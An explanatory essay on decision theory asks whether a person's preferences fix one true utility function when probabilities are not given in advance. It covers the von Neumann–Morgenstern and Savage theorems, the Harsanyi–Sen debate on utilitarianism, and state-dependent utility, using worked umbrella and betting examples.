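# Whether a person has one true utility function when probabilities are not fixed in advance

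## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how beliefs and values combine in choice. Its central concept is the utility function, which assigns a number to each possible result, with higher numbers for the results a person prefers. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions of consistency has such a function, and that only its unit and zero point are arbitrary. Their theorem does not settle whether a consistent person has one true utility function in general, because it covers gambles with given probabilities, and most choices in life do not come with them. An observer who watches someone choose a career or a medical treatment has to infer both her beliefs and her desires from the same behaviour, and more than one combination may fit.

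### An umbrella and two explanations

A woman takes an umbrella on a long walk. She may think rain is likely, or she may think it is unlikely but hate getting wet. Someone who sees only that she took the umbrella cannot tell which.

Decision theorists describe the problem in terms of states, outcomes, acts and preferences. A state is a way the world might be that she cannot control, here rain or no rain. An outcome is a result she cares about, and here there are three: she gets wet, she stays dry but has to carry the umbrella, or she stays dry with her hands free. An act is an option that assigns an outcome to each state. Leaving the umbrella at home assigns "wet" to rain and "dry, hands free" to no rain. To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take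 preferences to be judgements that explain choices, whereas a view popular among economists equates them with the choices themselves.

A probability can be a chance, which belongs to the set-up, like a fair coin's one-half chance of landing heads, or a credence, which is a person's own degree of belief. The walker isn't given a chance of rain, so she has to use her credence. Utility is the number attached to an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the sum of probability times utility over its possible outcomes. A person who maximises expected utility picks the act with the highest sum.

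The top row of numbers below comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The bottom row changes two of them.

| Explanation | Credence in rain | Utility: wet | Utility: dry, carrying umbrella | Utility: dry, hands free | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks rain likely | 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
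| She hates getting wet | 0.2 | −20 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 in the top row and 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 10 = 4 in the bottom row. It is also worth 4 for any other credence *p* in rain above zero if getting wet has a utility of 10 − 6/*p*. Her choice is therefore compatible with every opinion about the weather except certainty that it will stay dry.

Each row is a probability–utility pair, which consists of a credence function and a utility function that together represent her preferences. Pairs are equivalent if they rank every available option in the same order.

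The observer could rule out some possibilities by offering her more choices. One could be between a dry walk with the umbrella for certain and a fair coin toss that leads to either a soaking or a dry walk with her hands free. With the utilities in the top row, the toss is worth 5 and she is indifferent. With those in the bottom row, it is worth −5, and she would refuse any such gamble unless the chance of a soaking were below one in six. The two pairs were therefore equivalent only while her sole decision was whether to take the umbrella. The coin is useful because its probability does not depend on her beliefs about the weather. If every gamble on offer depended on her own unknown credences, the observer would have no such fixed probability to work from.

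The same difficulty arises in large decisions. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who both move their giving from a malaria charity to research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. April thinks the research is 10% likely to work and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn thinks it is 0.001% likely to work and that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion. Both arrive at an expected value of 1 billion lives and make the same donations. Nobody could tell from those donations that April had changed her mind about the facts and Autumn about morality.

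### Existence and uniqueness

A representation is a set of numbers, together with a rule for combining them, that reproduces a person's preferences. A representation theorem shows that such numbers exist whenever the preferences meet certain conditions, called coherence axioms. One of these is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Utility does not appear in the axioms, but a person who satisfies them ranks her options as if she were adding up probability times utility, even if she never calculates anything.

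A theorem of this type has two parts that are easy to confuse. Existence means that at least one representation fits her preferences. Uniqueness means that all the representations that fit differ from one another only in some stated, harmless way. In the umbrella case, existence is easy to establish, but uniqueness fails badly.

Which differences are harmless depends on what the numbers are for. If they only had to record an order, any numbers in the right order would serve, but expected utility also depends on the spacing between them. If the credence in rain stays at 0.6 and the three utilities change from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order. Yet leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it only 4, so leaving it becomes the better act. This happens because a dry walk with the umbrella is halfway between the worst outcome and the best on the original scale,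 but only a third of the way up on the new one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a survey of rivals to expected utility, explains the phrase "unique up to positive affine transformation" by comparing utility to temperature. To turn Celsius into Fahrenheit, multiply by 9/5 and add 32. Readings of 10, 20 and 30 degrees become 50, 68 and 86. The two gaps are still equal, but the size of a degree and the position of zero have changed, and the highest reading is no longer three times the lowest. Likewise, replacing *u* by *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than 0, changes only the unit and the zero point. Doubling all the utilities in the top row of the table and adding 3 turns a comparison of 5 with 4 into a comparison of 13 with 11, and she still takes the umbrella. A utility function that is "unique" in this sense therefore does not give outcomes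 absolute values or provide a way to compare one person's utilities with another's.

Theorems differ in how narrowly they determine a person's utilities and probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to preferences among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a stated probability for each, and it yields a utility function unique up to positive affine transformation. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences among acts, and obtained a single credence function as well. This required strong assumptions about which acts a person can compare. The axioms of the mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey don't require Savage's large stock of acts, but they leave a family of equivalent pairs of credence and utility functions. Two pairs in that family can differ on which of two events is more likely.

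Showing that a person's preferences can be represented by a pair of probability and utility functions does not by itself show that the pair describes her beliefs and desires. Some philosophers hold that a utility function describes something real, such as the strength of a desire, while others regard it as a convenient summary of preferences. A failure of uniqueness is serious for someone who holds the summary view and allows no evidence except preferences, because if two pairs fit all the preferences, nothing else could make one of them true.

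### Who speaks of a true utility function

According to the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, most people until the early twentieth century understood utility as a psychological quantity, often the amount of pleasure over pain. On that view, a true utility function would correctly record how good each outcome feels. Now that economists and philosophers define utility by preference, "true" usually distinguishes the preferences people would have without some kind of error from the ones they display.

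Economists who measure welfare have a practical need for the idea of a true utility function, because they judge policies by how far people get what they prefer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, recall an experiment in which students who owned a coffee mug and could sell it gave it a median value of $7.12, while those who chose between the mug and money gave it $3.12. An analyst who wants to know what the mug is worth to such people needs one figure, and the data do not show which figure is the mistake. The common response is to treat inconsistent choices as errors and reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on without them. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification and reject it.

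In one medical example, a physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments contradict one another. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed using corrected utilities in such cases. The physician fits the answers to a model that allows for distorted probabilities and an extra aversion to losses, removes these distortions, and uses the corrected utilities to choose a treatment. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes the same distinction in economic theory. In its model, people choose by a mismeasured version of their utility function, but their welfare depends on the actual one.

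Other economists correct beliefs. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed inferring a person's beliefs from his bets, comparing them with recorded frequencies, and working out what he would have chosen had his beliefs been right. Equivalent pairs are a problem for this method because they fit the same choices but can imply different conclusions about what would be good for the person. Suppose the true chance of rain on the walk is 0.3. If the woman took her umbrella because she thought rain likely, correcting her credence makes leaving it worth 7, and she would have done better to leave it. If she took it because she hates getting wet, the same correction makes leaving it worth 1, and she was right to take it.

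Some work on measuring utility assumes that a person has a true utility function. In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, for example, Chen and Liu (2026) assume that a person's answers vary around this function because of factors such as inattention and mood. They cite evidence that people's choices between gambles are consistent only about 75–85% of the time. Their method estimates the function from choices between pairs of lotteries. Because the function's unit and zero are arbitrary, they fix both by setting the utility of the lowest payoff at 0 and the highest at 1. Their lotteries have known probabilities, so they do not need to separate what the person believes from what she wants.

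Philosophers reach the idea by asking what is good for someone. One answer is whatever she would prefer after an idealisation. An idealisation is a specified change, such as giving her more information or making her preferences consistent, whose result is supposed to show what she really values. John Broome similarly holds that one thing is better than another just in case a rational person would prefer it. Daniel Hausman rejects all these views. He holds that well-being does not consist in satisfying even informed and rational preferences, though such preferences are often good evidence of it.

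Writers on AI want a machine to learn what people value from what they choose. Developers of large language models already do this in a limited form. Chen and Liu mention that they use people's choices between pairs of alternatives to estimate a reward function, the score that training then pushes the model to raise. People on LessWrong have long disputed whether a complete utility function lies behind such choices. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* argues that utility functions suit the design of a machine that ought to be predictable and have stable preferences, but mislead when applied to humans, who lack both qualities. A commenter replied that a human's "true" utility function is no doubt too complicated to compute, but that a much simpler one can still be worth assuming.

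*Against utility functions*, on the same forum, proposes more bluntly that we stop talking about utility functions in ethics for humans. It calls the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem "much weaker than it initially appears", because applying it involves hidden assumptions that people constantly violate, such as knowing probabilities to arbitrary precision. One reply was that these assumptions belong to a machine that calculates with an explicit utility function, not to the theorem. That is correct, since the axioms constrain preferences rather than calculations, so the walker doesn't need to know the probability of rain for the theorem to hold. But the complaint is still partly right, because we can't use the theorem to derive utilities from her choice about the umbrella until someone supplies that probability.

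### What has to stay fixed

A person's preferences determine her utilities only if the probabilities, the decision rule, and what counts as the same outcome are held fixed. The umbrella example shows why the probabilities must be fixed, since a change in the walker's credence in rain can exactly offset a change in her dislike of it without changing her preferences.

The decision rule is the formula that turns probabilities and utilities into a ranking of options. Expected utility is one such rule. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* covers several others, including rules in which the weight of an outcome depends partly on where it ranks among the gamble's possible results. Suppose a man is indifferent between $40 for certain and a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, then under expected utility $40 must have a utility of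 0.5, so on average a dollar above $40 adds less utility than a dollar below it. Under a rule that gives the better result of an even gamble a weight of only 0.4, $40 has a utility of 0.4, in proportion to the money, and his choice reflects aversion to risk instead of the declining value of extra dollars. The coin is fair, so his credence is the same in both cases and the difference comes only from the rule.

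What counts as the same outcome is the least obvious of the three. The table above has one column for staying dry while carrying the umbrella, whether in rain or in sunshine. If she feels foolish carrying it in sunshine, these are two outcomes with two utilities, and the observer has one more unknown. Utility is state-independent when an outcome has the same value in every state, and state-dependent otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet before an outing with friends. "I have a bathing suit" is worth more to her if the friends go to the beach than if they go to the tennis courts, so it has no single fixed value. The usual remedy is to describe the outcome in more detail, such as "I bring a bathing suit to the beach".

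This remedy makes it harder to use Savage's method of finding out what a person believes. He asks which event she would rather stake a given prize on, so the same prize must be available whichever event occurs. A prize whose description includes the beach is not available when everyone has gone to play tennis. To compare her credences in the two destinations, Savage would have to ask her about an act that brings a bathing suit to the beach on a day when her friends are at the tennis courts.

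## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept the walker's beliefs out of the problem by considering only gambles with known chances. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk*, a set of graduate lecture notes, treats the case of known chances as an intermediate step towards the more usual one, in which people have to form their own beliefs.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

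Suppose the walk has four possible outcomes, from worst to best: she gets soaked, stays at home, walks in the dry carrying her umbrella, or walks in the dry with her hands free. A lottery gives each outcome a stated chance, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery that gives it a chance of 1.

Lotteries can also have lotteries as prizes. If *L* and *M* are lotteries, *aL* + (1 − *a*)*M* is the lottery that gives *L* with chance *a* and *M* otherwise. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, an online reference on the history of economics, gives an example in which one prize has a chance of 0.2 in one lottery and 0.6 in another. If a fair coin decides which of the two a person plays, her overall chance of that prize is 0.4. The theory treats the two-stage gamble and the equivalent one-stage gamble as the same object. It therefore assumes she can do this arithmetic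 and cares only about the final outcomes and their chances, not about suspense or the number of draws.

In the axioms, *L* ≽ *M* means that she finds *L* at least as good as *M*, *L* ≻ *M* means that she strictly prefers *L* to *M*, and *L* ~ *M* means that she is indifferent between them.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, *L* ≽ *M* or *M* ≽ *L*. Offered a day at home or a walk with a 30% chance of a soaking, she prefers one or is indifferent, and "I can't compare them" is not a permitted answer.
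- Transitivity: if *L* ≽ *M* and *M* ≽ *N*, then *L* ≽ *N*. If she prefers free hands to carrying the umbrella, and carrying it to staying at home, she prefers free hands to staying at home.
- Continuity: if *L* ≻ *M* ≻ *N*, there are chances *a* and *b*, strictly between 0 and 1, for which *aL* + (1 − *a*)*N* ≻ *M* ≻ *bL* + (1 − *b*)*N*. She would leave the umbrella behind if the chance of a soaking were small enough, and take it if the chance were large enough.
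- Independence: for any *N* and any *a* above 0, *L* ≽ *M* if and only if *aL* + (1 − *a*)*N* ≽ *aM* + (1 − *a*)*N*. If she prefers carrying the umbrella to staying at home, she also prefers a coin toss between the umbrella and a soaking to a coin toss between home and a soaking.

According to the HET Website, this list comes from a 1967 paper by N. E. Jensen, and the 1944 original had no explicit independence axiom. The usual argument for independence is that the soaking has the same chance in both coin tosses, so her choice should depend only on what happens if the coin lands the other way. MIT OpenCourseWare also presents independence as consistency over time, since someone who violates it may choose one way before the toss and want to switch once the coin has landed. Later measurements show that people often violate independence.

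The axioms can be read as predictions or as advice. Psychologists have tested them as predictions, and Fishburn (1968), in *Utility Theory*, reported that most of the theories they had tested predicted many people's choices rather poorly. As advice, the axioms require a person whose preferences conflict to revise something, but Fishburn points out that they do not determine which judgement she should revise. If she prefers *L* to *M*, *M* to *N* and *N* to *L*, she can restore transitivity by reversing any one of the three preferences. Each reversal gives a different ranking, and the theorem applies only after she has made one of them.

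### Building the scale

We assign a utility of 0 to the worst outcome, a soaking, and 1 to the best, a dry walk with free hands. To find the utility of carrying the umbrella, we offer her a choice between a dry walk with it for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with chance *p* and the worst with chance 1 − *p*. She prefers the umbrella when *p* is 0 and the gamble when *p* is 1. If her preference switches at *p* = 0.5, she must be indifferent there. If she strictly preferred either option, then by continuity she would still prefer it after a slight change in *p*, and 0.5 would not be the switching point. Carrying the umbrella therefore has a utility of 0.5. Similarly, if she switches from staying at home to the gamble at 0.3, staying at home has a utility of 0.3.

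Each of these two numbers represents an indifference, and independence lets an observer use them to predict her other choices. For example, lottery *L* offers a 60% chance of a dry walk with the umbrella and a 40% chance of a day at home, while lottery *M* offers a 40% chance of a dry walk with free hands and a 60% chance of a soaking. She is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and an even gamble on the best and worst outcomes, so by independence she does not mind if that gamble replaces the umbrella in *L*. She also does not mind if a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome replaces the day at home. After both replacements, *L* contains only the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, compared with 0.40 in *M*.

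She therefore prefers *L*, again by independence. The two gambles now differ only in two chances in a hundred, which lead to free hands in one and a soaking in the other. She prefers free hands to a soaking, so she must prefer the gamble with the 0.42 chance.

The figure 0.42 is also the expected utility of *L*. This is no coincidence, because the sum that gives the chance of the best outcome after the replacements is the same sum as probability times utility. The general proof in MIT OpenCourseWare follows the same steps. Let *B* be the best outcome, *W* the worst, and *U*(*L*) the chance of *B* in the gamble between them that she finds exactly as good as *L*. Replacing *L* and *M* by their equivalent gambles inside a mixture gives

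*aL* + (1 − *a*)*M* ~ [*aU*(*L*) + (1 − *a*)*U*(*M*)]*B* + [the remaining chance]*W*,

so the utility of a mixture is the average of the utilities of its parts, weighted by their chances. Every lottery is a mixture of its outcomes. Its utility is therefore Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*), the sum over outcomes *x* of the chance of *x* times its utility.

Without independence, the replacements could fail. She might be indifferent between the umbrella and an even gamble on their own, but prefer the umbrella when each is mixed with the same large chance of a soaking. A utility of 0.5 for the umbrella would then fit the first comparison but not the second.

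### Why only two values are free

The uniqueness proof is short. Suppose that another function *v* also represents her preferences when she ranks lotteries by its expected value. Take any outcome *x* and let *p* be the chance at which she is indifferent between *x* and the gamble on *B* and *W*. Because *v* has to reproduce that indifference,

*v*(*x*) = *p* · *v*(*B*) + (1 − *p*) · *v*(*W*) = *v*(*W*) + *p* · [*v*(*B*) − *v*(*W*)].

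On the original scale, *u*(*x*) is *p*, so *v* = *au* + *b*, where *a* = *v*(*B*) − *v*(*W*) and *b* = *v*(*W*). Since *B* is better than *W*, *a* is positive. One can choose any values for *B* and *W* as long as *B* gets the higher number, and the indifferences then determine all the other values.

Because she is indifferent at an even chance, the utility of carrying the umbrella must be halfway between that of a soaking and that of free hands. This rules out the explanation in the umbrella table that she hates getting wet, which put carrying the umbrella five-sixths of the way up from a soaking to free hands.

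HET Website proves the same result with ratios. For any outcome *x* between *W* and *B*, the ratio [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*W*)] / [*u*(*B*) − *u*(*W*)] equals the indifference chance, so it is the same in every function that fits. The theorem therefore determines the relative sizes of differences in utility. If going from a soaking to a day at home adds 0.3 on one scale and going from a soaking to the umbrella adds 0.5, the second gain is five-thirds of the first on every permitted scale.

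### Where the stated chances enter

Each utility in this construction is a chance stated in a gamble. Carrying the umbrella has utility 0.5 because she found it equally good to a gamble with a known 0.5 chance of the best outcome. Suppose the gamble is instead a bet on the weather, which gives her free hands on a dry walk if it stays dry and a soaking if it rains. If she is indifferent between this bet and carrying the umbrella, the utility of carrying it equals her credence that it will stay dry. An observer who does not know her credence learns only that the two numbers are equal. Both could be 0.5 or both could be 0.8, so the proof can't determine the utility.

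The axioms include no states of the world or beliefs about them. Two people who disagree completely about tomorrow's weather can have identical preferences among lotteries, and the theorem then gives them the same utility function. Inferring what either of them expects therefore requires a different theorem, such as Savage's.

To apply the theorem to a real person, though, an observer has to assume that she believes the stated chances. Suppose she suspects that the organisers have rigged the draw, so that the best outcome comes up only 40% of the time instead of the advertised 50%. If she maximises expected utility using her own probabilities, her indifference means that carrying the umbrella has a utility of 0.4, but an observer who trusts the advertisement will record 0.5. The observer could instead replace the chances with credences obtained in some other way, but the resulting utilities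 would then be only as well determined as those credences.

### The same preferences with different spacing

The uniqueness proof applies only to functions whose expected values match her preferences. √*u*, an example in MIT OpenCourseWare, is not one of them. She is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and the even gamble, but √*u* gives carrying the umbrella a value of about 0.71 and the gamble an expected value of 0.5.

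But this is a reason to reject √*u* only if she has to rank lotteries by expected value. Let φ be any strictly increasing function and let *u*\* = φ(*u*). She can instead rank lotteries by Σ *p*(*x*) · φ⁻¹(*u*\*(*x*)), where φ⁻¹ is the function that undoes φ. Each term is then *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) again, so her ranking stays the same, whereas switching to a rank-dependent rule can change which gambles a person prefers. The table applies this change of formula to the walker, with φ as the square and then as the square root.

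| Outcome | *u* | *u*² | √*u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soaking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day at home | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Dry, carrying umbrella | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Dry, hands free | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How to rank lotteries | average the values | average their square roots | average their squares |

In the *u* column, getting out of the rain with an umbrella and then being rid of the umbrella are equal gains. In the *u*² column, the second gain is three times as large as the first, and in the √*u* column, the first is about 2.4 times as large as the second. No choice she could make between lotteries would be evidence for one column over another.

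Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state that the axioms concern only which lottery a person prefers. The axioms do not by themselves justify choosing a function whose expected value represents those preferences rather than an increasing transformation of that function. The usual choice is certainly the most convenient, because its values can be averaged directly, without first taking square roots, for example.

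There would be a reason if outcomes were good for her to some definite degree, independent of gambles. If *u*² measures that degree, she is cautious, because she would accept an outcome worth 0.25 for certain in place of a gamble worth 0.5 on average. If √*u* measures it, she is bold, because she would give up a certain 0.71 for the same gamble. If *u* measures it, she is neither cautious nor bold.

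### Does the scale measure how good outcomes are?

Economists and philosophers have argued about these columns since the economist John Harsanyi used the theorem to defend utilitarianism. Utilitarians hold that the goodness of a situation is the sum of the well-being of the people in it. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill gave almost no reason for adding well-being up instead of combining it in some other way.

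Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem of 1955 was meant to supply the reason. It assumes that each person's ranking of lotteries and society's overall ranking all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It also assumes a Pareto condition, under which two lotteries that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall, and a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall. It follows that a weighted sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represents the overall ranking. *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (Coulhon and Mongin, 1989) gives a short proof. By the Pareto condition, overall utility depends only on individual utilities. Both overall and individual utilities of a mixture are probability-weighted averages of the utilities of its component lotteries, so overall utility must be a linear function of individual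 utilities.

Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, both have the walker's utilities and count equally. In the first situation, both walk in the dry carrying umbrellas. In the second, Ann walks in the dry with her hands free and Ben gets soaked. The sum of *u* is 1 in both, so the situations are equally good overall. But if *u*² measures well-being, the totals are 0.5 and 1, and a utilitarian should prefer the second. Harsanyi's ranking would then add up the square roots of well-being, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. Philosophers call that view prioritarianism, a rival of utilitarianism.

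Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's theorem does not show that social welfare is the sum of anything Bentham cared about. Classical utilitarians had a notion of individual welfare that had nothing to do with risk, he argued, while Harsanyi's numbers have meaning only for predicting choices among lotteries. John Weymark sharpened the objection in 1991 by pointing to the freedom to choose φ. If we use φ to transform the individuals' utilities, the same overall ranking no longer appears as a plain sum, although no preference has changed. Weymark concluded that the linear form has no significance.

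Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" (quoted in Greaves). If society ought to choose policies by adding up people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, he saw no benefit in refusing to call those utilities welfare. This is a good reply to someone who cares only about which policy to choose, because every column in the table leads to the same policies when paired with the right formula, but it doesn't answer someone who wants to know whether those policies maximise total well-being. Sen imagined a critic asking what his alternative welfare numbers stood for, and answered that they reflected his own views, reached by introspection, of people's welfare levels and the differences between them.

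John Broome tried to derive the spacing between utilities from the theory itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with both a preference relation and an operation that mixes lotteries. Broome holds that a full description of a person's preferences has to include this operation, and that it gives the differences between utilities a meaning. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had ignored this feature of the theory, but denies that it provides a compelling ethical reason to use the resulting scale. The walker's indifference shows that the umbrella is as good as an even mixture of the best and worst outcomes. It shows that the umbrella is halfway between them in goodness only if an even mixture is also halfway, which is false on both the cautious and the bold reading.

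Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi while granting Sen an independent measure of welfare. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by adding up people's welfare on that measure. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the Pareto condition. They prove that, if people's possible situations vary enough, the independent measure must have the same spacing as von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

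The case of Ann and Ben shows why. Suppose that well-being is *u*², and that a fair coin decides which of them walks with free hands and which gets soaked. Each is indifferent between the coin toss and both carrying umbrellas, because each has an expected utility of 0.5 either way. The Pareto condition then implies that the two options are equally good overall. But total well-being is 1 whichever way the coin lands, and only 0.5 if both carry umbrellas. Independence implies that the coin toss is as good as either of its results, so it is better than the umbrellas. A utilitarian who adds up *u*² therefore contradicts herself, and to keep her measure she must give up either the Pareto condition for gambles or one of the axioms for the overall ranking.

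She might well do so. Greaves mentions critics who reject the Pareto condition for gambles because they value equality for its own sake, and others who doubt that the axioms should govern overall goodness. Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument therefore makes Sen's position harder to defend without refuting it. Their argument is still better than simply adding an axiom that equates differences in welfare with differences in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which they themselves call question-begging.

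Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, by questioning whether Sen's independent measure exists. She compares "well-being" with "big" as applied to cubes. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't determine which. She suggests that before decision theory, talk about amounts of well-being was similarly indeterminate between several scales. On this view, Harsanyi chose one meaning, as physicists did when relativity showed that "mass" could refer to two different quantities. Given that choice, his theorem supports a weighted form of utilitarianism. Greaves accepts that it does not support equal weights, since each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, and sets that problem aside. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made a similar comparison with temperature, which only ordered things as hotter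 or colder until thermometry gave the intervals a meaning.

Greaves's argument is strongest where she asks what other scale could measure well-being. Squaring *u* produces another scale, but one defined in terms of *u*. She considers three proposals that don't start from *u*. If well-being is happiness, one might count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, but there may be infinitely many, and a step near the top of the scale may matter less than a step near the bottom. One might use whatever quantity in the brain turns out to underlie happiness, such as the rate at which certain neurons fire, but nobody knows what it is or why it should measure importance. One might add up separate contributions from health, education, housing and so on, but these don't contribute separately. The von Neumann–Morgenstern scale at least comes from judgements about what is better for someone.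 Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" either refers to that scale or is indeterminate between it and others.

People do ordinarily compare the sizes of gains, however. Greaves herself calls it a platitude that $100 does more for a person on the breadline than for the same person when comfortably off. But a poor man might prefer an even chance of $200 or nothing to $100 for certain. His von Neumann–Morgenstern scale then assigns more value to the second hundred dollars than to the first, which conflicts with the platitude. Greaves's version of the theorem starts from which lotteries are better for a person, so she can reply that the gamble is worse for him even though he prefers it. But then someone has to judge how good a gamble is for him without relying on his preferences, and his choices no longer determine his utilities.

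## How Savage derives probabilities from preferences

Savage's book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) does without stated chances and derives both credences and utilities from the way a person ranks acts.

### From bets to credences

Suppose we offer the walker a choice between a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $100 if her train is late. If she takes the bet on rain, Savage infers that she thinks rain is more likely than a late train. The prize is the same, so he assumes that her choice can depend only on how likely she thinks each event is. If she is indifferent, he infers that she thinks the two events are equally likely.

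These comparisons only rank events. To assign numbers, Savage needs a large supply of events that she considers equally likely, such as sequences of coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails. If she doesn't mind which sequence wins the prize, her credence in each must be 1/1,024. We can then compare a bet on rain with bets on larger and larger sets of sequences. If she prefers betting on rain to betting on 614 sequences, but prefers betting on 615 sequences to betting on rain, her credence in rain is between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses narrow the range, and Savage assumes infinitely many states to reduce it to a single number. Her indifference makes the sequences equally likely for her, so he does not have to assume that the coin is fair.

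Once every event has a credence, every act becomes a lottery. A bet of $100 on rain, for example, gives $100 with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4. The person's utilities then come from the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction.

Jean Baccelli's *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021) gives the usual statement of Savage's uniqueness result, that the utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation and the credence function is unique. This holds only among representations in which an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that restriction, an observer cannot read a person's exact degrees of belief from her choices alone. If $100 is worth more to the walker in rain than in sunshine, for example, she might bet on rain rather than on a late train even though she thinks the late train is more likely.

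### What the axioms require of the prizes

Two of Savage's axioms are supposed to deal with this difficulty. The third requires that if she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers it given any event, except null events, which are those in which she doesn't care what she gets. The fourth requires that which event she would rather bet on not depend on the size of the prize. If she would rather bet on rain than on a late train for a $100 prize, she must also prefer to bet on rain for a $9 prize.

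The economist Robert Aumann questioned this approach in a letter to Savage, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). He described a man who bets on whether his wife will survive an operation. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) works out four ways such a man might react to her death. In each, he has definite credences and maximises expected utility, and a dollar has a utility of 1 for him if his wife survives.

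In the first version, he would become more cautious with money if she died, so that *x* dollars would then be worth √*x* to him instead of *x*. He gives the operation an even chance of success. Suppose he can bet either on her death or on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can occur only if she survives. With a prize of $100, the bet on the unlikely event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. With a prize of $9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.5. He therefore prefers the bet on the unlikely event when the prize is $100 and the bet on her death when it is $9, although his beliefs have not changed, which violates the fourth axiom.

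In the second version, if she died, he would turn to prayer and meditation and prefer less money to more, which violates the third axiom. He would rather bet on something impossible than on her death, so an observer using Savage's method would have to conclude that he thinks her death is less likely than something impossible.

Neither man seems irrational, and Baccelli denies that the fourth axiom is a compelling requirement of rationality. The axiom states a condition under which bets can measure belief, and a person may fail to meet it simply because bereavement would change his attitude to risk. An observer can at least detect that these two men violate the axioms and refuse to draw conclusions about their beliefs.

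The other two versions are more troublesome because the man satisfies all the axioms. Suppose he would enjoy everything half as much after his wife's death, so each dollar would be worth half as much to him. He still thinks survival and death equally likely. For any prize, a bet on her survival is worth twice as much to him as a bet on her death, so Savage's method gives survival a probability of two-thirds. In the last version, nothing would matter to him if she died. Bets on her death are therefore worthless to him, and Savage's method gives her death a probability of zero, although he thinks it as likely as her survival.

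Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, explains the difference by distinguishing state-independent preferences from state-independent utilities. Savage's third and fourth axioms require state-independent preferences. The man who would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died has such preferences, since he wants more money whether or not she survives and the size of the prize never changes which event he bets on. But his utilities are state-dependent. His preferences guarantee that some state-independent utility function, paired with a credence of two-thirds in her survival, represents him, but not that this function describes how much he cares about money in each state.

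### Why the credences are not unique

The general argument takes one line of algebra. Let *P* be a person's credence function and let *U*(*s*, *x*) be the utility to her of outcome *x* in state *s*. Choose any other credence function *Q* that gives zero probability to the same states as *P*. For every other state, define a new utility function

*V*(*s*, *x*) = *U*(*s*, *x*) · *P*(*s*) / *Q*(*s*).

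An act *f* leads to outcome *f*(*s*) in state *s*. Its expected utility according to the new pair is

Σ *Q*(*s*) · *V*(*s*, *f*(*s*)) = Σ *Q*(*s*) · [*P*(*s*) / *Q*(*s*)] · *U*(*s*, *f*(*s*)) = Σ *P*(*s*) · *U*(*s*, *f*(*s*)).

*Q* cancels in every state, so every act has the same expected utility as before. The observer therefore cannot distinguish the two pairs, however many choices they offer.

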